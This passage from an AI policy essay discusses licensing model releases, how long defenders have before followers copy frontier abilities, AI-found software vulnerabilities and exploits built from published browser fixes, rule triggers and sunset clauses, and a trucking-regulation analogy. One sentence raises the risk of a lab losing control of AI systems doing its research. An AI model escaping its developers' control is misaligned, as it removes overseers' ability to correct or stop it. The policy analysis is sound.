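Nobody has measured these rates, so the percentages shouldn't be taken literally, but comparing them across rows and columns is still informative. A defender who needs one month has a better chance with the short lag than a defender who needs five months has with the long lag. A government that wants more from a license may therefore achieve more by helping hospitals install updates quickly than by trying to delay the copies.

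Sixty-four days would be enough to give trusted defenders the new model, look for flaws in the most widely used software, fix the worst ones and warn the operators of critical systems. With 175 days, power companies could also patch machines they can rarely shut down and practice recovering from an attack, and DNA companies might introduce better screening. Neither period is long enough to develop a vaccine or replace old control systems, so that work has to begin when researchers can see an ability coming. Toner thinks this point has already passed for models that help novices make known pathogens.

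Organizations with early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 had such a head start. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues, who regard the release of GLM-5.3 in August as putting similarly capable models in the hands of malicious users. By Barry's measure, however, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of about the start of the year, before Mythos Preview, so some of the head start may have remained.

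Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the fix reaches them, and publishing the fix before then can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to attacks on six recent versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing. The count of 10,000 discoveries is therefore a poor measure of how much safer people are. Officials would learn more from the share of machines that had received the fixes. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes AI-assisted discoveries to people who can act on them, but the announcement gave no figures on repairs.

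Commey also warns that restriction may delay the wrong people. A foreign intelligence service can steal a model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign substitute, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software probably can't. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives the attackers an advantage. It may still be worthwhile because it stops the much larger number of casual attackers, who have no other route. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 sets of assumptions and found that each was best in some of them. Permanent restriction was best in 18 percent of cases, but the figure ranged from 8 to 32 percent depending on how widely the assumptions varied. A government can't use this comparison to choose a policy, but can use it to decide which facts to collect.

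A slow license could also take away most of the leader's reward. If officials took 60 days to approve a model and an unlicensed follower was 64 days behind, the leader would have four days to sell its product before a cheap copy appeared. With a lag of 175 days, it would have 115. If followers learn from the leader's released model, however, delaying the release would delay the copies too. Giving defenders access to the model 30 days before its release would increase their preparation time from 64 days to 94.

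The limit of L months applies only to abilities that are dangerous whoever has them. Some risks arise at the frontier itself, such as a lab losing control of AI systems that do its research. Controlling that risk is just as worthwhile when a follower is six months behind, so requiring a license to develop the most advanced systems could still be useful even if requiring one to release them had become much less useful.

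### Rules that change with the market

A government can't know today which of the three markets it will face in 2030, so it should write rules that change when the market does. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) shows how the right policy can reverse. It models one company that supplies an AI model and two that adapt it with their own data and sell the results. When computing is expensive, policies that increase price competition between the two sellers benefit consumers, but subsidies for computing don't. When computing is cheap, the subsidies benefit consumers and the price competition policies don't. Lower prices leave the sellers less reason to improve their products, and this loss can outweigh the savings. The model is too simple to predict when policy should change, but it is a good argument against making either measure permanent.

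Legislators can build in change with triggers, which start or stop a rule when something measurable happens, and with sunset clauses, which end a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Commey suggests four events that should reopen a decision about releasing a model: new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, evidence that people are removing the safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protections. A broader set of triggers might look like this, though the numbers are only examples:

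| Event | Change in the rules |
|---|---|
| Independent suppliers stay within three months of the leader for two years | Equal-access rules for models end |
| One company's lead grows to more than a year | Equal-access rules return |
| An open-weight model matches a restricted ability | Officials review the restriction and put more money into defenses |
| A dangerous ability can run on a home computer | Cloud checks aimed at that ability end |
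| A new model passes a danger test | Safety standards apply before release, whatever the size of its developer |

Each trigger needs to name its measure, because the size of the gap depends on the test. In November, the gap was about two months on Raschka's general index but more than six months on Barry's hacking index. Labs might also try to influence a measure that decided whether a rule applied to them, so an independent body should choose the tests and change them from time to time.

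Rules based on market power, such as equal-access rules, should end after perhaps three years unless legislators renew them, because the companies that benefit from an outdated rule will lobby to keep it. If an equal-access rule expires too early, some customers will pay too much or lose a supplier until the legislature restores it, but that is tolerable. Rules based on danger should stay in force until officials show that they no longer help, with a compulsory review every year or two, because a safety rule that expires during a political deadlock could lead to irreversible harm. Restrictions on access to a particular model can still expire sooner.

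American trucking shows what can happen when rules outlast the market that justified them. Congress began regulating railroads in 1887, when many towns had no other way to ship their goods. By the 1920s, trucks were competing with railroads, but Congress extended the controls to trucks rather than loosening them for railroads. Under the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, a new interstate trucking company generally had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and it had to publish its rates.

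Trucking was never a natural monopoly, since anyone with a truck could enter the business. But railroads wanted protection from cheaper rivals, established truckers wanted protection from newcomers, and the Depression had made competition look ruinous. The controls raised prices. The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 exempted farm products, and when courts ruled in the 1950s that the exemption covered fresh and frozen poultry, the price of hauling poultry fell by about a third. Congress didn't remove most of the controls on entry and prices until 1980.

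If the government controlled the leading AI labs' prices or required them to prove a public need for each new model, the labs could complain with some justice, as the railroads did, that open-weight rivals escaped the same rules. Extending the rules to everyone would protect the leading labs from the competition that had made the rules unnecessary, even though it would look fair.

Some rules made sense for trucks as well as trains. The 1935 act also let the Interstate Commerce Commission limit truck drivers' working hours. Federal limits are still in force, because a tired driver is dangerous no matter how many trucking companies there are.
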